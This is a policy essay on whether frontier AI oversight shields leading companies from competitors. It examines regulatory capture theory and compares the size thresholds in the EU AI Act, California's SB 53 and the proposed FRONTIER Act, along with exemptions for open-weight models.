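# Designing frontier AI oversight so that it does not protect the leading companies

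## The charge that oversight protects the leading AI companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Developers train them on large amounts of data, using an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by this number, known as training compute, and several laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Few companies can pay for training on that scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers compete with them. A much larger group of start-ups, universities and open-source projects trains smaller models or adapts models that others have released.

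Governments watch the frontier because new dangers are likely to appear there first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists what a frontier developer might have to do: check training data for security flaws, harden its models against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), monitor use for illicit requests, publish information about risks, and hand models to the government for national-security tests before release. Some of this is already law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). More demanding proposals would require developers to get a license before training or releasing a model.

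Critics object that the companies already at the frontier are best able to meet oversight requirements, so rules meant to restrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would shield them from competitors. This entrenchment critique draws on half a century of economic writing about regulation.

### Two kinds of capture

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler disputed the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article.

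Stigler argued that an industry with political power does not simply take cash from the treasury because a subsidy attracts new firms, and the money is then split among a growing number of rivals. Control over who may enter the industry avoids this problem, so he expected any industry with enough influence to seek it.

Later scholars found this too simple. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, and show that policy shifted away from it and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that a company profits from a rule is not enough, because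 officials make mistakes and a rule that serves the public can also suit a large firm. In one chapter, David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examine a textbook case, the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. They found essentially no evidence for the common explanation that the refusal was due to incumbent broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors off the air. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

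Capture also comes in two kinds. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler had in mind, incumbents use rules to keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, they weaken the rules until they no longer bind any important company. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the same book's concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is now probably considerably more common.

The difference matters for design because fixing one kind can cause the other. A lawmaker who fears entry barriers will exempt small firms, lighten duties and avoid licenses, and a company that wants weak rules will ask for much the same. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) independently raised the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act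 that would have exempted it. The provision would have lowered a barrier to entry, because Mistral was a young challenger to the American leaders, but it would also have let a well-connected developer of general-purpose models escape the rules.

A rule may be worth keeping even if companies have captured it. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when it leaves the public worse off than having no rule, and weak when it only reduces the rule's benefit. In the simplest version, capture is strong when the loss it causes is greater than the rule's benefits minus its costs. A rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 4 is therefore still worth keeping if capture causes a loss of less than 6. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. A critic who argues against having a rule because the incumbents will bend it needs some estimate of that loss, which is hard to get for frontier AI.

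### How the critique arose

The charge took its present form in 2023. On May 16 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new agency and a mix of licensing and testing requirements that developers would have to meet before releasing a model, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, also asked for a regulator, while IBM's witness preferred rules for specific uses of AI. Senators of both parties backed a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licensing as one option for the most capable models. The paper was written by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

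To critics, this looked like an example of Stigler's theory, because the market leader was inviting the state to decide who could compete with it. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI now use "regulatory capture" only in this narrow sense, to describe incumbents who back strict rules such as licenses in order to block newcomers. They also doubt the sincerity of some accusers, since companies sometimes allege capture when it suits their own interests, and they cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

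People with quite different politics have since taken up the critique. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to the general law of fraud, injury and contract. In the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Timothy Noah (2026) thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, and objects only to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

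Critics argue that oversight will protect incumbents, whatever policymakers intend. In their view, it imposes duties that take money and time, and officials cannot write those duties well without technical knowledge, most of which the leading companies hold. These companies also have the strongest reason to take part in writing the rules. Dickinson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argues that the gains from a favourable rule go to a few firms, while the costs are spread thinly across a public that will not organize against it. Keeping rivals out may be worth more to an incumbent than it spends on compliance. Rules are also slow to change, because agencies that face heavy procedure and the threat of lawsuits put off updating them.

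Most of these premises are plausible, but the premise that incumbents will find barriers worth the cost is doubtful. Superior knowledge and concentrated gains explain why the leading companies will have influence, but not whether they will use it to seek stricter or laxer rules. If a company expects compliance to cost it more than competition would, it will press for lax rules, and the same premises then imply corrosive capture. Stigler's own evidence also counts against the critics. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An AI law that spares small developers would fit that pattern.

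### Five routes to entrenchment

Accusing a company of capture should require proof of intent. Lawmakers shouldn't apply that standard when designing rules, because they should care whether a rule shuts out competitors even if nobody wanted it to. A rule could come to favour incumbents in five main ways.

1. Fixed compliance costs. If a mandatory assessment costs $1 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends a hundredth of one percent of it, and a company with $10 million spends a tenth. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose view the blog Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes, argues that costs of this sort under the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller American banks to exit.
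2. Permission that an authority can delay or refuse. Stigler noted in 1971 that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.
3. Rules copied from incumbents' own practice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.
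4. Regulators or auditors who depend on incumbents for staff, money or access. Another of the interviewees recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.
5. Rules that outlive their reason. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms, once they had met the US workplace standard for cotton dust, stopped asking for changes to it, presumably because the cost of meeting it now deterred newcomers.

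The airline case is the best documented of these examples. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closer than any other American case to a full proof of capture, though even there they see room for doubt. They are sceptical of the cotton dust story because inertia or public support could equally explain why the standard stayed as it was. The Schumer anecdote shows a connection but not whether it had any effect.

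Oversight can also protect the leading companies without any lobbying. Fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for small firms, and so are thresholds that stay the same as the technology advances. Ball points out that a threshold set to cover only today's frontier models will soon cover a far broader range, including models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

The same five questions therefore apply to any oversight design. What does compliance cost a newcomer, compared with an incumbent? Does anyone have to grant permission, and how long may they take? Who wrote the standard? Who employs, pays and gives access to the people who check compliance? What forces lawmakers to revisit the rule? A design that does well on all five must still bind the leading companies, or it replaces entry-barrier capture with corrosive capture.

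### What policy experts saw

The most direct evidence on influence over AI policy comes from Wei and colleagues, who held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American civil society, three people from European think tanks and one from a British think tank. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

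Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Their examples included talk of a race with China and the voluntary safety policies that companies publish before lawmakers act. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies influence research by funding it or controlling the computing power it needs, came up in 10. Information management, chiefly withholding facts about models and how companies build them, came up in nine. The status that technical experts and famous executives enjoy among officials came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

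A majority of the experts worried that companies would bring about weak regulation or none, citing attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its computing thresholds. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them thought that AI developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully. Another thought the worry was misplaced in a field where a single training run can cost a billion dollars, presumably because that price already keeps newcomers out.

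Neither reason is as strong now as it was then. The leading developers sell their models on a very large scale. The cost of training protects companies at the frontier, but it protects those just behind it far less. Ball estimates that a capability that is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A company that could never match the leaders' newest model might well match last year's, and a fixed threshold would then apply to it.

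The study's sample was small and not random, and it covered only American policy, at a time when no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. Because the experts chose from a prepared table, the counts show which channels they recognized as important but give little evidence of how much any channel changed a law. The researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. This excluded the leading companies and also the start-ups that an entry barrier would hurt, and the absence of start-ups may help explain why so few interviews dwelt on competition. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows that the field is far from agreeing on what the public interest is, as a diagnosis of capture requires.

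Later work with other methods also points mostly to corrosive pressure. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent kinds were framing public debate and evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously. The most common justifications included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, both arguments for fewer rules. However, news coverage is a poor measure of how often something happens, and an article about a company's conduct seldom proves its intent.

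There is less support for the idea that companies win by swamping officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal dockets, the files in which US agencies collect responses to proposed rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. But the study covers only public comments, the part of the process that everyone can see. The experts in the interview study were more concerned about private meetings and about what companies choose not to disclose.

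### The industry's lobbying record

Ball offers the strongest reply to the critics. He writes that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition." If he is right, the critics are accusing AI companies of a strategy their industry has rarely used. His claim would also fit Moss and Carpenter's view that corrosive capture predominates, and the fears of most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees.

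Ball opposes a central regulator and does not offer the point as a defence of one. He thinks a regulator would attract many other interest groups, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of which have reason to slow down a technology that threatens their work. The agency could then come under the influence of groups that compete with AI, a possibility that the entrenchment critique leaves out.

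The claim about lobbying has thin support, however. Ball's only evidence is a footnote on Amazon, which draws on the legal scholar Lina Khan's account of how the company grew by getting around antitrust law. In it, Ball says that large technology firms have often turned existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. One company's dealings with one body of law cannot show how a whole industry lobbies. The example does suggest that these companies are good at exploiting existing rules, which is what the critics expect them to do with AI oversight.

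The record may also be a poor guide to this case, because an industry that has never had a licensing agency has had little occasion to lobby one. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate to create such an agency. Whatever his motive, that is at least an exception to the pattern Ball describes.

Even a spotless lobbying record would answer only part of the charge, because barriers can arise without companies asking for them. Examples include a fixed cost, a threshold that becomes outdated, and an auditor who cannot work without access granted by an incumbent. Ball himself calls the risk of capture "a crucial topic" for anyone who would regulate frontier companies, and he builds safeguards against it into his proposal.

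## Size thresholds that spare smaller developers

Exempting small companies is the most direct answer to the complaint that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on newcomers than on companies like Google. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all written some version of this into law. An exemption doesn't change who writes the standards or checks compliance, so it blocks only one of the routes to entrenchment. It is also hard to draft, because a frontier AI lab can have hardly any customers and only a few hundred employees but several billion dollars to spend.

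### Three measures of size

Lawmakers measure size by training compute, by revenue or by development spending, and usually by some combination.

Training compute is the threshold most closely tied to the model. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows before starting a run roughly how many operations it will take, because it has to buy or rent the chips. California's law and the main federal bill count the original run together with any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, often for a narrower purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

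Revenue is a familiar measure that accountants already audit, and it indicates how well a company can pay for lawyers, evaluators and paperwork. But it has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a lab funded by investors may have almost no revenue.

Development spending is the newest measure. The federal bill defines it as money paid for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Spending tracks a company's ambition better than revenue does, but it is the hardest of the three measures to establish from outside, particularly for a company that designs chips, rents out data centers and trains models. Because spending on security and evaluation counts, a lab that spends more on either moves a little closer to the heavier duties. Drafters could easily exclude those two items.

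Under SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, officials who propose new definitions of which developers it covers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result (AGORA law database, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). None of the three measures does well on every criterion. Developers can predict their compute but mostly keep it secret, and revenue is easy to verify for a listed company but not for a private one.

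### How the laws combine them

The EU bases its thresholds on compute alone. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the AI Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 operations. The heavier duties (model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity) begin at 10^25, though the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model. Under the Act's preamble, small firms should have simpler ways to comply, but a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 operations has the same duties as Google.

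California's first bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, along with costly fine-tuned versions of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost of the model with the revenue of the company. A developer above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has much greater obligations. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

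According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53's author raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. The same amendments let companies below the threshold publish a simpler report. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only companies above $500 million, a common simplification, but a developer with less revenue must still publish the simpler report if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

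The federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two committees that day as the latest action. A month later, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee vote, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The bill would displace state laws on the same subjects.

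To enter the bill's middle tier, a developer must have both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The 36 months apply to revenue as well as spending, so a company can pass the middle tier's revenue test with an average of about $17 million a year. Officials would recalculate both totals on the first day of every month and include affiliates. The bill calls its middle tier "large frontier developers", the same phrase that California uses for a quite different group.

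| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a basic report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; make no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| California, large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Also publish and follow a frontier AI framework; summarize risk assessments with each new model; send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
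| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Also publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; register and pay a fee |
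| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months | Also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test was a response to criticism of an earlier discussion draft, which imposed its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Canary Institute objected in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) that a revenue test would let a rich lab with nothing to sell train frontier models without any of the bill's duties. It called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion. The sponsors then added a base tier with no revenue condition and tied the upper tiers to spending. One sponsor, Representative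 Scott Franklin, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, that the spending test would exempt start-ups from the heavier rules. The Canary Institute estimates that the top tier covers roughly five companies.

### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

Suppose that complying with a framework, an audit and the related paperwork costs $4 million a year, whatever the size of the company. The figure is only an illustration. The burden is the cost divided by revenue:

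- at $40 million in revenue, $4 million is 10 percent;
- at $500 million, it is 0.8 percent;
- at $20 billion, it is 0.02 percent.

Relative to revenue, the cost would be 500 times as high for a company with $40 million in revenue as for one with $20 billion, and that could well decide whether the smaller company stays in the market. California's threshold removes this cost for every company with revenue below $500 million. A company just above the threshold still pays 40 times as much, relative to its revenue, as the $20 billion company, but a cost of 0.8 percent of revenue is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

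Compliance costs are only partly fixed. A company with more models has more to assess, and the top tier of the federal bill adds duties that the other tiers lack. Both put more of the burden on incumbents, so the simple division overstates the disadvantage of small firms.

Comparing costs with revenue also overstates the disadvantage because revenue is a poor guide to what an investor-funded company can afford, which matters more for AI labs than for most businesses. A company can fall into the federal bill's middle tier with revenue averaging about $17 million a year, and a $4 million cost would be 24 percent of that. But such a company must also have spent at least $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, and $4 million is 1.2 percent of that.

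### Three invented labs

Three hypothetical labs, each with a model trained above 10^26 operations, illustrate the gap between the laws. Lab A resembles today's leaders, Lab B has a product and some paying customers, and Lab C is a research company that has sold almost nothing. The last two columns again assume a compliance cost of $4 million a year, with spending spread evenly over the three years.

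| Lab | Revenue | AI spending over three years | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Cost as share of yearly revenue | Cost as share of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion a year | $30 billion | Large | Top tier | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| B | $80 million a year | $3 billion | Not large | Middle tier | 5% | 0.4% |
| C | $20 million over three years | $2 billion | Not large | Base tier | 60% | 0.6% |

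Every law puts Lab A in the heaviest category, but state and federal lawmakers treat Lab B differently. Lab B's revenue is less than a sixth of California's threshold, so the state would require it to publish a basic report with each model and report serious incidents. The federal bill would also require it to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. Compliance would take 0.4 percent of the billion dollars Lab B has to spend each year, so the federal bill is less harsh than Lab B's revenue alone suggests.

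Lab C escapes the heavier duties under both, though it must still file the base-tier reports. It has spent $2 billion on frontier AI, twice what the federal middle tier requires, but the bill also requires $50 million in revenue, which Lab C has not earned. The sponsors closed about half of the loophole that the Canary Institute credited them with closing. A lab like Sutskever's would now have to report incidents, but it could stay out of the middle tier indefinitely by not selling anything.

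Lab C would have to publish little. The base-tier report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework, but Lab C has no duty to have a framework, so it could presumably release a frontier model and have no assessments to list. It also would not have to give the government summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, even though a lab that sells nothing is the most likely to use its models internally.

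The revenue condition in the middle tier seems to serve little purpose. A company that has spent a billion dollars on AI in three years is not small, and a cost of $4 million a year would not keep it out of the market. The best argument for the condition is probably that it would spare a publicly funded research consortium with large costs and no income, but a short exemption for non-commercial projects could do the same. B and C belong in the same tier, and the spending test alone would put them there.

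A bank with $30 billion in revenue might train a single model above 10^26 operations and spend $300 million on AI over three years. California would treat it as a large frontier developer because of its mortgage revenue, while the federal bill would leave it in the base tier.

### Danger doesn't follow revenue

The best-known objection to size thresholds comes from Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He warned that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He was objecting to a threshold based on model size, since SB 1047 had no revenue test, but the objection applies more strongly to revenue, which is less closely related to what a model can do. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed the next year, is narrower than the bill he vetoed. It kept the compute threshold and exempted developers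 with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. The legislature acknowledged the problem in the law's opening findings, noting that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that new dangers appear first in the largest models. On this view, a threshold gives everyone some warning, because a lab two years behind will mostly reproduce abilities that the leaders have already tested and that governments have had time to prepare for. This reasoning is sound, and it is why compute works as a trigger, but it holds only while small developers stay well behind. It also assumes that society uses the interval to prepare, since a model that can help design a weapon is not made safer by earlier models with the same ability.

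Another reply is to keep a light duty on every developer above the compute line, as California and the federal bill both do. The Canary Institute identified a gap in the federal design. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. But only the licensed verifiers who work for the top tier have a duty to bring such a risk to the Secretary. An incident at Lab C would reach an Under Secretary, who has no obligation to pass it on. Extending the duty to the Under Secretary would add no burden on small developers.

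Some legislators have tried to write thresholds that cover small but dangerous models. An early version of New York's bill had a separate tier for distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs, that cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 probably prompted this. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent only about $6 million on that model, though the work leading up to it cost far more. New York dropped the tier, and CSIS thinks legislators likely saw that it would miss small, powerful models made with other techniques. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer that has spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the past 12 months. This would include a cheap model from a developer with a large total budget but exempt a university lab that fine-tunes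 a model on a small grant.

### The jump in cost at the line

Any threshold creates a point where a little more growth triggers a new cost. If the $4 million cost applies once revenue passes $500 million, a company that earns ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales needs another $40 million in sales to recover it. Some companies might decide not to grow past the threshold.

Economists have measured this behavior in France, where many labor rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms and found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above. From the size of the distortion, they estimated that the rules cost a firm above the threshold the equivalent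 of a 2.3 percent tax on its wage bill. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages cannot easily fall and 1.3 percent if they can.

In France, workers lost the most, large firms lost somewhat, and small firms gained, because they avoided the cost of the regulation and could hire at lower wages. The size threshold therefore protected small firms from large ones, but it also led some productive small firms to stay small. In AI, the same effect would mean fewer challengers growing into rivals of OpenAI or Google.

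This pattern may not carry over well to AI labs. A French manufacturer with 49 employees may stay at that size for decades, but a successful AI lab grows much faster. One that doubles its revenue every year would pass from $500 million to $540 million in about six weeks, so it has little reason to hold back for the sake of $4 million. Bunching is more plausible at the federal bill's $50 million revenue line, since a lab can stay below it by delaying a product, and its investors may not mind.

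Lawmakers can also phase in obligations through multiple tiers and grace periods. Once the federal bill's first year is over, a company that enters the middle tier has only 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while OpenAI would have had a year's notice for the same task. Giving every newcomer to the tier a full year would reduce safety only slightly, because the incident-reporting duties would already apply.

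The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a test of regulation that gives small firms little exemption. Enforcement began in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Within a week of enforcement, the websites had cut the number of suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had both faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

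Critics of AI oversight often cite findings of this kind, and the study supports them on the direction of the effect, at least in the short run. But the mechanism differs somewhat from the fixed-cost arithmetic, because the websites were customers choosing among suppliers, and they dropped the less familiar ones when using them became legally risky. Exempting small suppliers might not have saved them. The same could happen in AI if a hospital or a bank decides to buy only from developers with a published framework and a clean audit, whatever the law requires of the others. Small developers should therefore be able to opt in to the heavier duties, perhaps with public help to pay for them.

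### Thresholds that age

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as chips improve. More companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and rules written for the leaders begin to reach companies well behind them, as Ball warned. By CSIS's count, the research group Epoch AI had estimates in May 2026 for only three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so the true count was probably higher. The legal publisher JD Supra reports a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

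As algorithms improve, training a model to a given ability takes fewer operations, so models as capable as last year's best begin to fall below the threshold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running models, and training compute may fall at a different rate. If it fell as fast, an ability that took 10^26 operations this year would take about 8 × 10^24 next year, which is below both the EU and American thresholds.

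Raising the compute threshold would spare companies that trail the frontier but exempt a larger number of dangerous models. Lowering it would cover those models but also many small developers. Lawmakers who rely on compute alone, as in the EU's general rule, have to choose between these errors. Adding a size test can avoid that choice. If revenue or spending determines which companies take on the expensive duties, the compute threshold can be set quite low without hurting small developers, because those that cross it only have to file a short report and disclose accidents.

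### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that oversight apply to companies rather than individual models, based on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a less useful signal because developers now get better results by letting a model reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training count. They also point out that much of what worries governments depends on how a company behaves, including whether it guards its model weights and how it uses unreleased models internally. These practices don't vary neatly from one model to the next.

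A spending threshold is attractive for avoiding entrenchment. A start-up would not spend a billion dollars unintentionally, so the threshold does not begin to cover small companies as computing gets cheaper. It also spares developers from having to work out again for each model whether the rules apply.

A threshold based only on company size would miss the case that worried Newsom, a small company with a dangerous model. It would also cover firms that spend heavily on AI but build nothing like a frontier model, such as a carmaker working on self-driving. The existing American designs avoid the second problem by first requiring a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and then considering the company's size. This hybrid seems better than either test alone, provided that the compute threshold can be lowered as well as raised.

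A company-based rule also has to define the company's boundaries correctly, or a large company could avoid the rule by putting its frontier work in a small subsidiary. California counts the revenue of affiliates under direct or indirect control. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might leave out a parent that owns a lab directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company's lawyers could exploit it.

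### Who may move the line

Every threshold will become outdated, so the power to change it matters as much as the number. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under authority granted by the AI Act. This power and the power to designate individual models make the European system the quickest to adapt, but they also leave developers just below the threshold less certain of their regulatory status.

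In California, only the legislature can change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, though not to add less well-funded companies without a new law. The final version removed that power. From January 2027, the Department of Technology will instead send the legislature yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions, and it must align them with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. This prevents an official from extending the rules to small companies without a vote, but it also means that a threshold set in 2025 stays in force until legislators change it.

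Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill creates, "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The ban on reductions fits poorly with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold to capture the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are the main reason to lower the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary may not do. When the bill came out, the Canary Institute was preparing comments for the sponsors and planned to recommend, among other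 things, that the threshold be allowed to fall.

There is a respectable argument for letting an official raise thresholds but not lower them. Lowering them can bring new companies under the rules, and incumbents would have good reason to press for that once they had paid their own compliance costs. Allowing only increases prevents this route to entry-barrier capture, but it still permits corrosive capture. The same Under Secretary could raise the top tier's thresholds from $5 billion and $10 billion to figures that only two or three companies meet, and the companies just above the present thresholds would have the money and the motive to ask for it. The statutory criteria and a public comment period provide some protection against this.

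A better rule would let officials move the compute line in either direction, because a lower line would bring small developers only the light base-tier duties. The revenue and spending lines, which decide who pays for audits and verifiers, could rise with inflation, and any further change would need a vote in Congress. Whichever rule Congress chooses, carrying it out will take staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the review of thresholds among the new office's many jobs, alongside licensing verifiers and reading every incident report. The bill appropriates no money for any of them.

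## Exemptions for open-weight models

Lawmakers can also exempt a developer because of how it releases its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Most proposals for frontier oversight assume that developers keep their weights private, which suits the companies that already do.

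### Duties only a closed developer can perform

A company that runs its own model can log misuse, close an abuser's account, quickly tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, the company has none of these powers over copies that others have downloaded. As eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains, whoever runs a copy has to take over access control, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement.

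A rule can therefore shut out open developers without mentioning them. Suppose a law requires every developer above a compute threshold to monitor its users and to be able to shut its model down within a day. A closed company could comply with some extra engineering on its existing systems. An open developer could not comply however much it spent, so the rule would effectively ban releasing weights. Unlike a fixed compliance cost, this ban would be as much of an obstacle for Amazon as for a start-up.

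Closed incumbents would gain from such a ban, because open models are cheap competition. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, on American servers, for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. A closed company that wanted this business could ask for mandatory monitoring instead of a ban. It already does such monitoring, so the requirement would turn its existing practice into a barrier to entry.

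Companies with closed models have warned about open ones. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills. His warning suited OpenAI's business, but it may also have been right.
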